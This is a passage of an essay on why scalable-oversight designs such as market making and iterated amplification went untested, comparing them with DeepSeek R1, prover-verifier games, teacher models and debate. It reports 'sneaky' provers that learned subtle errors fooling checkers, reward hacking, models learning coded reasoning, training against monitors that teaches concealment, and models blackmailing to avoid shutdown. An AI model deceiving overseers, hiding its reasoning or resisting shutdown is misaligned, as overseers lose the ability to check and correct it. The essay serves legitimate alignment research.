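R1 also doesn't learn to skip its reasoning. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to suggest immediately what the search took 1,600 steps to find, whereas R1-Zero learned to write more before answering. The mathematics examples in R1's third stage averaged about 6,000 tokens. Amplification needs M to learn to produce the result directly so that H can build on it in the next round. R1's training makes each attempt more reliable, but the model still has to redo most of the work for every question.

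Long reasoning improves accuracy in a way that repeated short attempts do not. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, scored 9.3 per cent on AIME with one attempt and only 13.4 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers. R1 scored 79.8 per cent with one attempt. Guo and colleagues explain that separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model that reasons at length can notice a mistake and go back. Voting still raised R1's score to 86.7 per cent, so a single long attempt misses some answers that the model can find.

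Christiano wrote his comparison seven years before o1, so he was not describing reasoning models. DeepSeek's documented connection with AlphaGo is a failed attempt to use tree search, which Guo and colleagues tried because of its success in Go. They divided answers into smaller parts so that the model could explore different ways of continuing. But a text can continue in vastly more ways than a board game, and when they limited the search, the model could get stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train the network that the search relied on to judge unfinished answers.

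### Why the comparison is weaker for safety

Christiano hoped that amplification could work without a reward function, since nobody knows how to write one that captures what people want. AlphaGo Zero repeats a procedure that improves its choice of moves. Similarly, if developers could find a procedure that made a system more capable while keeping it aligned, they could repeat it until the system was very capable. Christiano said that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not keep a system aligned, but that thinking longer might, if the system started out close enough to aligned.

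R1 produces longer reasoning, but its training rewards correct answers, so a line of reasoning becomes more likely if it leads to the right answer, whether or not a careful person would have reasoned that way. In this respect, the training is closer to optimizing for a simple goal than to giving a well-meaning person more time to think. This does little harm on competition problems, but it removes Christiano's reason for expecting the result to be aligned.

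Go also makes it easy to miss the difference between ability and alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observed that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating the two. A Go program that wins more games is better in every way that matters to its developers, but a transit planner could become much better at getting plans accepted without its plans becoming any better for the city.

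A reader of Christiano's post pointed out another difference, that somebody eventually wins a game of Go even if both players move at random. The result keeps the network's judgements tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this partly motivated the experiments he and his colleagues published in 2018.

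R1's answer key does the same job as the result of a game, but it also limits this training to questions whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the reward training because it is hard to tell whether they are correct, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no reliable reward for tasks such as writing. The question of whether to build transit design A also lacks a reliable reward. R1's success is therefore good evidence about tasks that a program can check, but not about the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

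Another reader thought the hardest part of amplification was making the copying step safe, because ordinary supervised learning could produce a model with goals of its own. Someone replied by citing Christiano's suggestions of adversarial training, verification and transparency. DeepSeek's published recipe applies none of these methods to its 800,000 examples. It only selects the examples for correctness and readability, which affects what outputs the model learns to copy but not why it learns to produce them.

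### A constraint with a moving anchor

In one version of amplification with an auxiliary reward, M earns as much reward as it can while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. DeepSeek's training also discourages the model from moving too far from something. For each attempt, it maximises roughly

push from the reward − 0.001 × distance from a reference model,

where the distance depends on how differently the two models would rate the attempt's probability. If the model being trained is twice as likely as the reference model to write a certain answer, the distance for that answer is about 0.19, and the penalty is about 0.0002. This is tiny beside a push of 1.7, although it can become large if the two models differ greatly.

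The reference model is an earlier version of the same model, and DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version every 400 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, so this happened about 25 times. If the penalty allowed the model to move one unit every 400 steps, it could end up 26 units from where it started. Guo and colleagues say they updated the reference to balance stability against the model's freedom to explore, and they were not trying to keep the model close to human judgement.

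Hubinger chose HCH as an anchor because people can reason about whether it is safe. They have no similar basis for judging an earlier version of R1 safe, and there is no description of the limit of R1's training comparable to HCH. If training on rewards went on forever, the model would settle on whatever reasoning earned the most reward on the training questions, but people could predict very little from this about how it would handle a question that has no answer key.

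The order of the stages also differs. Hubinger preferred to finish with imitation, whereas R1 alternates between imitation and reward and finishes with reward.

R1's third stage gives some evidence on whether M would keep skills learned from rewards once it went back to imitation, which was one of Hubinger's doubts. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) explains that DeepSeek used the rewarded model only to write examples, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy scored 78.1 per cent on AIME, compared with 74.0 for the model from stage 2. Imitation therefore preserved the skill, but the examples came from the rewarded model. M would instead imitate a human who consults M, so it would keep a skill only if the human used it.

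The first stage is closer to that situation, because people had edited the examples to suit human readers. Its score of 59.0 was well below R1-Zero's 77.9, but Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples, so the lower score doesn't show that human-style reasoning is worse. They do argue elsewhere in the paper that copying human reasoning limits models to what the human examples contain, which is the restriction Hubinger valued in imitation.

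DeepSeek's smaller models loosely resemble amplification alongside reinforcement learning, in which developers train an agent by reward, teach M about it and deploy only M. They support Hubinger's view that one model can learn another's behaviour fairly easily. But he wanted M to help a person understand the agent, whereas DeepSeek's smaller models learn to write what R1 would write, which doesn't require anyone to understand R1. They would also learn any bad habits in the 800,000 examples.

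### Models that call copies of themselves

A recursive language model comes closer to Amp(M), because it splits up a task and calls copies of itself on the parts. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) uses this to handle texts that are too long for a model to read at once. The text stays outside the model, in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text, calls itself on each passage it chooses, and combines the results. For example, given 10,000 pages of a city's transport records, the model could search for the crowded routes, have a copy summarise the complaints about each one, and compare the summaries.

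Zhang and colleagues report that this works on texts more than ten times longer than a model could normally read. They tested it with GPT-5 on four kinds of task. The method's median gain was 26 per cent over repeatedly summarising the text to make it fit, and 13 per cent over Claude Code, a commercial programming assistant, at a similar cost.

In these experiments the main model can call copies of itself, but by default those copies can't call further copies. Amp(M) also has only one layer of calls, and repeated training adds deeper layers, as in the unbounded tree of HCH. Without that training, a recursive language model is a single use of Amp(M), with M in H's place.

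Running more layers directly would be a different way to build the tree. Zhang and colleagues suggested that others try this, and *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeats their main experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It warns that recursion can cause models to overthink and make redundant calls, with long delays, far more text and answers in the wrong format. Christiano's training loop avoids some of this extra computation because M answers directly at the end of each round.

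Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model specifically to work this way. It improved on the model it came from by a median of 28 per cent, and on three long-text tasks it approached the quality of GPT-5 without recursion. This shows that even a small model can get better at dividing up work, which the human does in amplification. But this model learns to make good use of copies of itself, whereas M is supposed to learn to work without them.

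If developers rewarded the main model for a correct final answer and passed that reward on to the copies it had called, each copy would learn to give answers that helped its caller succeed, as M does in amplification with an auxiliary reward. But the caller would be another copy of M, so the method would lose the incentive for transparency that Hubinger hoped to get from involving H. The copies might do just as well with abbreviations that only they could follow.

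The scale of training explains why developers leave the person out. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during its training. If one person spent a minute considering each, the job would take more than 40 working years. Hubinger's designs let M take H's place some of the time, but at this scale H could take part in only a small fraction of the training.

### Training a model to be checked

In amplification alongside reinforcement learning, M also has to make an agent's behaviour clear to H. Researchers have tested the related idea of rewarding a strong model if a weaker one can follow its work.

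In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from before the training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). DeepSeek's R1-Zero had a milder form of the problem, mixing languages, and DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language slightly lowered performance.

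Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, together with a small one, the verifier. The prover had used roughly 1,000 times as much computation in its original training. Each round went like this:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, from a mixture of right and wrong ones.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and writes several solutions to a problem.
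3. A helpful prover gets a high reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
4. The new solutions join the mixture, and developers train a new verifier for the next round.

The version that worked best puts heavy weight on being convincing. Suppose the verifier's average score for a group of helpful solutions is 2. A correct solution that scores 3 gets a reward of 1, and a wrong solution that scores 3 gets −1. Any solution that scores below 2 also gets −1, even if it is correct. The prover therefore has to find correct solutions that the verifier, a much weaker model, can recognise as correct.

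This preserved about half of the improvement from training on correctness alone. For example, if training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 40 to 80 per cent, the more readable model would reach about 60. People could judge its solutions as well as they could judge those from the start of training. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that solutions a small model could check were also easier for people to check.

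That result gives some support to Hubinger's hope that a model that must inform a weaker reader will become easier to oversee. But the verifier's size mattered. The method worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the provers were weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to read. Similarly, a large M may be a poor substitute for H if the aim is answers that H can follow.

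The sneaky prover shows how training can go wrong when a reader's opinion is the only reward. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, but later ones often had a single subtle error, such as translating a sentence into the wrong equation. People caught fewer of these errors as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study had design flaws. In a separate test, they rewarded provers only for convincing the verifier, without telling them to deceive it, and the provers' accuracy fell below 20 per cent against some of the smaller verifiers from early rounds.

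Kirchner and colleagues cite the 2018 amplification paper and hope that answers weaker models can check will also be easier for people to check. Their method also resembles market making, because the sneaky prover learns to produce misleading arguments and the verifier learns to resist them. But the verifier learns from an answer key, whereas M in market making learns from H's final belief. The answer key is also the only thing in this experiment that distinguishes the helpful prover from the sneaky one.

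The prover may have lost accuracy because it has to solve problems and explain its solutions at the same time. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes separating the two jobs. Developers first train a solver to be as accurate as possible, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a weaker model can check it.

The solver and translator resemble Hubinger's π and M, but M learns alongside π and then replaces it. The translator starts training only after the solver has finished, and it is useless without the solver.

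### Training a model to teach

Cetin and colleagues train a teacher model to explain solutions to a student model. The teacher receives a problem with its correct solution and writes an explanation that connects them. The student, a smaller or similar model, then reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher's reward depends on how much probability the student assigns to the correct solution.

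The reward is roughly

how well the student predicts the solution − λ × how surprising the student finds the explanation,

where λ is a weight. The second part stops the teacher from simply stating the answer. Suppose λ is 0.5, and the student gives the correct solution a probability of 0.6 after a careful explanation. The first part is the logarithm of 0.6, or −0.51. If the explanation surprises the student by 0.2, the total is −0.61. An explanation that blurts out the answer might raise the probability to 0.99, but if the student would never have expected that line from the problem alone, the surprise might be 3. The total would then be −1.51, so training favours the careful explanation.

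The first part is almost the same as the prediction loss in amplification alongside reinforcement learning, except that it uses the known solution in place of π's actions. Cetin and colleagues' method also gives every explanation a useful score, even when the teacher couldn't have solved the problem itself, so it avoids the trouble R1 has with questions R1 always gets wrong.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, then used its explanations to train new students. The table gives the students' average scores, in per cent, on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

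| Student | Before training | After learning from much larger reasoning models | After learning from the 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The teacher's lead over the larger models is small. On AIME, which has 30 questions, it is one extra correct answer per student. But the teacher did about as well as reasoning models many times its size, and its explanations needed no editing. It also taught a student more than four times its size. A model can therefore learn to explain problems usefully without being the best at solving them, which is encouraging for the idea of an M that explains a more capable π.

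The teacher still had the correct solution, but H has no equivalent when M explains an unfamiliar agent. The reward also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and its second part measures only whether each step seems natural to the student. A false explanation, such as the one about the bus driver's break, could therefore score well on both parts of the reward by being unsurprising and leading to good predictions.

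The teacher and student also have different roles from M and H. Developers can deploy the student, and they no longer need the teacher once the student has learned from the explanations. Hubinger wanted to deploy M, with H asking it questions.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The part of R1 closest to Hubinger's catastrophe penalty is the safety reward in its last training stage. DeepSeek trained a model to recognise unsafe replies, using replies labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to 106,000 prompts. It used this model and a similar one for helpfulness in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with such models could lead to reward hacking.

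The safety judge rates R1's replies to prompts. It does not inspect R1's internal workings or estimate what R1 would do in untested situations. R1 doesn't help the judge, so the judge doesn't improve as R1 becomes more capable. Training on the judge's ratings could make R1 refuse to explain how to make explosives, but the judge is not designed to detect a model that behaves well only until its overseers lose control.

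Developers can also check a model's written reasoning for problems. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it monitors its most advanced models in most of their uses, including every internal use that involves tools. It uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and again before release. It treats monitoring as one of several protections, along with measures such as isolating models from the internet.

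Like Hubinger's overseer, a monitor looks at more than the final answer. The overseer's judgement was supposed to change M during training, but a monitor can be useful by alerting people. Training a model against a monitor may teach it to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up, as Hubinger feared would happen with his overseer.

DeepSeek's helpfulness judge scores only R1's final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning behind it. The safety judge scores the reasoning too, which rewards R1 for reasoning that looks safe. Guo and colleagues wanted to catch harmful content wherever it appeared, which is sensible for a public model whose reasoning users can read, but scoring the reasoning could make it less useful as evidence of what the model is doing.

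There is some evidence that reasoning models can't easily disguise their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a study in which researchers told models how to reason, such as by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models were below 10 per cent. In their final answers, the same models followed such instructions 37.8 to 69.3 per cent of the time. Training on checkable answers reduced control over the reasoning by more than a factor of ten.

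OpenAI regarded these results as encouraging. Its GPT-5.4 Thinking model controlled its reasoning only 0.3 per cent of the time in long passages. This figure may not apply to the most capable models, because GPT-5.4 Thinking is older than GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI has held back until it meets the company's safety standards.

The test also measures whether a model can change its reasoning when asked. Training can change the reasoning without such a request, as it did when a model learned to use coded summaries in MONA's loan environment. A model could score close to zero on the test and still learn a similar habit if its rewards favoured it.

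## Why was none of the designs built?

Nobody who proposed these designs appears to have announced dropping one or explained why it went no further, so any explanation rests on indirect evidence. The designs may have cost too much or depended on methods that nobody had. Their proponents may have moved on, or other projects may have adopted the useful parts. A simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may also have worked well enough that few people looked for anything better.

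Debate helps to test these explanations. It shared many of the designs' problems, yet researchers tried it repeatedly.

### Cost

All four designs need human judgement during training. If H takes 20 minutes to read a market-making transcript and settle on a probability, training on 10,000 transcripts would take H about 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work. The catastrophe penalty also adds to the human time needed. Hubinger thought that applying it throughout training could take significantly more of the overseer's time than occasional inspections, although a model trained to pass the checks might also pass them sooner.

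The combined designs also require developers to run an environment that produces the rewards. Hubinger expected this to take a lot of resources if the environment was hard to simulate or involved the real world. Market making and amplification alongside reinforcement learning both require a second model, though he expected developers to have enough resources for the fine-tuning that market making needs.

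Debate takes about as much human time as market making, since a person judges each debate once. Hubinger warned that relying on a human judge greatly reduces the amount of training data, so a debate model would have to learn much more from each game than programs that play Go or StarCraft do. He suggested replacing the judge with a model trained to predict the judge's decisions, but noted that this could create new safety problems. Experimenters could do the same with market making.

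OpenAI could also afford to have people rate summaries of whole novels in 2021. Cost may therefore explain why no developer trained a leading model with one of these designs, but not the lack of small experiments. The 1,000-coin game needs no human judges, because a program can calculate H's estimate with a simple formula.

### Missing methods

Market making had no agreed training method, as the dispute over the coin game showed. The main loop of approval-based amplification, however, was ready to try in 2020, because Hubinger had named two existing methods that could train M on ratings. One was Deep TAMER, which trains a system on a person's evaluations of its actions.

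All four designs lacked a way to check for myopia. When a reader asked in 2020 whether an algorithm could do this or a person would have to judge, Hubinger said that nobody knew. He thought the answer depended on better transparency tools, a better understanding of the algorithms inside trained models, and better definitions of myopia.

In November 2021, Hubinger was still working on the definition. In the comments on his post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, he cited LCDT, a decision rule for agents that reason as though their choices can't affect other agents. He considered it proof that a system could safely imitate HCH and do nothing else. But LCDT needs a built-in concept of an agent, and he doubted that the final solution would look much like LCDT.

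Others in the discussion questioned whether a myopic system could be useful. As they understood Eliezer Yudkowsky, he thought a long-term plan can succeed only if something has reasoned about the long term. For example, a tram line that opens in ten years needs a planner who thinks ten years ahead. If M is too myopic to do this, its plans will be poor. If M instead copies a planner who does, it may also copy the planner's dangerous habits.

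Hubinger answered that M can reason about the next ten years without having goals for what happens in them. M would work out the consequences of a tram plan only because HCH would consider them, and its only goal would be to produce the plan HCH would produce. He agreed that M would be deceptive if it imitated something deceptive, so developers would have to choose something safe for it to imitate. Running HCH itself would be far too inefficient. The commenters did not reach agreement.

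The lack of a test for myopia is a good reason for not building the complete designs. It is a weaker reason for not testing their main training loops, because debate had the same gap. Hubinger's version of debate needs a check that rules out deception but still lets the second debater argue for a position it does not believe. He also saw a problem in teaching debaters to catch deceptive models, since developers would seem to need deceptive models for practice. Researchers left out both parts and went ahead with debate.

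### What the proponents did next

Hubinger seems to have come closest to stepping back from market making in his 2021 comments. When asked for a myopic objective more powerful than imitating HCH, he gave market making as an example but called it "a very tricky one" and perhaps not the best candidate. He suspected that a myopic M or Adv would exploit weaknesses in human approval in unsafe ways, but would not be deceptive. He thought this was less bad than deception but still a serious problem.

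He preferred another example, imitative generalization, in which HCH judges how plausible each hypothesis is before seeing the data. Training then looks for the hypothesis with the highest value of

HCH's probability for the hypothesis × probability of the data if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose bus passenger numbers have fallen. HCH gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that higher fares are the cause and 0.2 to the hypothesis that cancelled trains are. If the data have a probability of 0.05 under the first hypothesis and 0.3 under the second, the products are 0.03 and 0.06, so training selects the cancelled-trains hypothesis. People judge how plausible each hypothesis is, and the model handles more data than they could read.

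In the same discussion, Hubinger said that HCH was probably safe but not capable enough for the most important tasks. This affects the combined designs most, because he had recommended ending their training with imitation so that HCH would be the limit. If HCH is too weak, ending training this way would lose much of what the rewards were meant to add.

He later joined the AI developer Anthropic, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes him as leading its alignment stress-testing team. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) lists the research he considered most important, including interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them). The list also includes scalable oversight, but he did not mention any of the four designs.

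Christiano's interests also changed. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes him as relatively optimistic about iterated amplification. In spring 2021, he said in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, that he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. He had always expected to return to them, so his departure does not show that he had lost faith in amplification.

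By December 2021, according to AXRP, Christiano was a researcher at the Alignment Research Center and on the board of Ought. That month the centre published its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which is about how to train one model to report truthfully what another model knows. M has a similar task in amplification alongside reinforcement learning, so Christiano kept working on the problem behind that design, but not on the design itself.

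A reader of Christiano's writings on amplification later asked whether anyone was still pursuing it, because one of his articles, from March 2021, suggested that he had found problems with it and moved to imitative generalization. A reply in *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* called amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems but "still not really fleshed out", and said every version so far was unsatisfactory in some way.

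Ought put its work on supervised reasoning into Elicit, which does not use the approval loop.

The proponents' moves fit the timing well, but they explain less well why nobody else took over the work, since the procedures for all four designs were public.

### Later mentions of market making

In *AI safety via market making*, the post that introduced the proposal, Hubinger invited other people to test it. He predicted that training would make M better than the original language model at forecasting what a person would think after hearing the relevant arguments, and he thought that testing this would be highly valuable. Such a test doesn't require the catastrophe penalty or cross-examination, but in the trials that followed, in 2024 and 2025, researchers only prompted existing models.

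A list under the post shows 21 other posts and six comments that link to it:

| Year | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4 | 3 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the posts from 2020 are about debate or complexity classes, or are issues of a newsletter. Later ones include a recruitment notice for DeepMind's alignment teams, a set of exercises, and a broad survey of alignment research. The latest is Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* from April 2025. None of the titles refers to an experiment with market making. Links are only weak evidence of interest, because a writer may mention a design in passing.

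In March 2026, the AI Alignment Forum's topic page *Market making (AI safety technique)* was still a stub listing three posts. According to its edit history, Evan R. Murphy created the page and added all three, including Hubinger's original post and Murphy's own post on how interpretability could help with alignment.

The third, *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), is by Irving, Shah and Hubinger. It links to market making, and Irving had helped invent debate, so at least some people who could have organised experiments knew about the design. Market making is therefore unlikely to have gone untested only because nobody had heard of it.

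### Parts that moved into other work

Researchers may have had less reason to build a full design because other projects took over its useful parts. The evidence for this is strongest for approval-based amplification, because OpenAI's book-summarization project and MONA both drew on Christiano's ideas, though not on Hubinger's version of them.

The book project appeared in 2021 and could have drawn effort away from approval-based amplification, but MONA didn't appear until 2025, when the design had gone nearly five years without a full test.

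Market making influenced Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's information markets, but their paper dates from 2026, so it can't explain why nobody trained M and Adv before then. Reasoning models also came too late to explain why the combined designs were neglected early on, and DeepSeek doesn't trace any of R1's methods to those designs in its account of the model.

### When human feedback is enough

RLHF usually relies on reward modelling, with people comparing a model's answers. This is close to approval-based amplification without M's help for the raters.

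How useful M's help is depends on the task. If raters working alone pick the better of two short summaries 95 per cent of the time, and M's help raises this to 97 per cent, a developer would gain little for the extra effort. M's help could matter a great deal if the raters are comparing transit plans and do only slightly better than chance by themselves. The designs were for tasks that raters judge poorly on their own, while most early commercial uses of language models were closer to tasks that raters could already judge well.

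In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. His account shows that he intended this work to lead to amplification. He planned to apply RLHF to language models in the first half of 2018 and to have an early version of amplification by about the end of that year. An attempt with the language models of 2017 did not look promising enough to expand, and both steps took about 2.5 times as long as he had planned. If he made the plans in mid-2017, the 18 months he allowed for amplification became nearly four years, which would fit the book summaries of 2021.

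According to a comment under the post, apparently also by Christiano, the delay occurred because most methods that built on RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. The writer had expected debate and the splitting of tasks to produce interesting results with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude, meaning that the models had to be roughly 100 times larger if size was what they lacked.

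This is the most direct explanation anyone involved has given for why such methods stalled. It suggests that a researcher who tried one of the four designs in 2020 might have learned only that the model was too weak. But it concerns debate and task-splitting in general, and it became less relevant once larger models were available.

Developers may not have needed the designs even by November 2025. Hubinger thought at the time that people could still understand what models were doing by reading their outputs, and that help from other models was useful because some records were very long, not because people couldn't understand them. He thought models were only then becoming capable enough for developers to start putting ideas for scalable oversight into practice.

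Anthropic's alignment lead reports in *Alignment is not solved* that simple methods were very effective. Developers added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and misbehaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

The same post also gives some evidence that RLHF did not simply take everyone's attention. Anthropic's scalable oversight researchers spent much of 2025 working on the general problem of hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress for reasons they did not fully understand. Their best guess was that the tasks for which they had reliable labels did not benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had nothing to improve. The post does not name the techniques, so it is only weak evidence about any one of the four designs.

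### Why researchers tested debate

Debate had experimental results from the beginning. In the 2018 paper that proposed it, Irving and colleagues trained a program to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program's accuracy was 59.4 per cent, and rose to 88.9 per cent when two competing debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates between language models, with humans and models as judges. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that only they could read. Human judges answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly without help and 88 per cent after a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48 to 76 per cent. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the best, rather than by training them.

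*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) covered a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Debate was better than direct answering when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information. The reading experiments therefore look like a favourable case for debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained the debaters. Judges became more accurate as the models got better at winning, but training a single model to persuade the judge did not have this effect.

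Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues followed in 2025 with their software for comparing debate with other forms of oversight. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving is chief scientist, has worked on the theory. Its 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on the method, including that a model good at debate is mostly honest and that it stays honest once deployed. In the 2026 experiments where several models revise their answers together, researchers measured whether the group got more answers right, not whether a weak judge could supervise a strong debater.

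None of these experiments tested the transparency tools in Hubinger's version of debate. Someone could have run similarly partial tests of market making, using two fine-tuned models and a judge, or of approval-based amplification, using assisted raters and no catastrophe penalty.

Debate's rules probably made it easier to test than market making. Two people can debate in front of a third without any AI, and OpenAI used such debates to look for weaknesses in the method. Each debate also has a winner, so developers can train a model against a copy of itself, as they had already done for Go. People could act out market making too, but it has no winner and its incentives are harder to follow.

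Debate also had support from a succession of organisations. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to start with RLHF, then use debate to go beyond it. In April 2021, AXRP introduced Beth Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI and interviewed her about her work on debate, which she called closely related to amplification. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute later took up debate too.

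A forum post described market making, and the overview covered each of the combined designs in a few pages. Hubinger worked at a small nonprofit when he wrote about them. Möhn's unfinished attempt to extend amplification to reinforcement learning shows how much a project can depend on one person.

Approval-based amplification was the only one of the three with institutional backing, as Christiano at OpenAI and the researchers at Ought both favoured approval. It also came closest to a real test, in the book summaries. This suggests that institutional backing helps a proposal get at least partly tested. But there are only a few cases, and a proposal's prospects of being tested may instead help it win backing, because organisations tend to adopt ideas that already look promising.

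### The evidence for each explanation

In the table, "documented" means that someone involved described the factor for that design, or that published work shows what became of the design's ideas. "Inferred" means the factor is a reasonable conclusion from related evidence, and "unsupported" means there is no good evidence for it or the timing is wrong. Even a documented factor may not be why nobody built the design.

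| Design | Cost | Missing methods | Proponents moved on | Parts moved into other work | Human feedback was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making | Inferred | Documented | Inferred | Unsupported | Inferred |
| Approval-based amplification | Inferred | Documented, for the catastrophe penalty only | Inferred | Documented, through Christiano's earlier ideas | Inferred |
| Amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported |
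| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Documented | Documented | Inferred | Unsupported | Unsupported |
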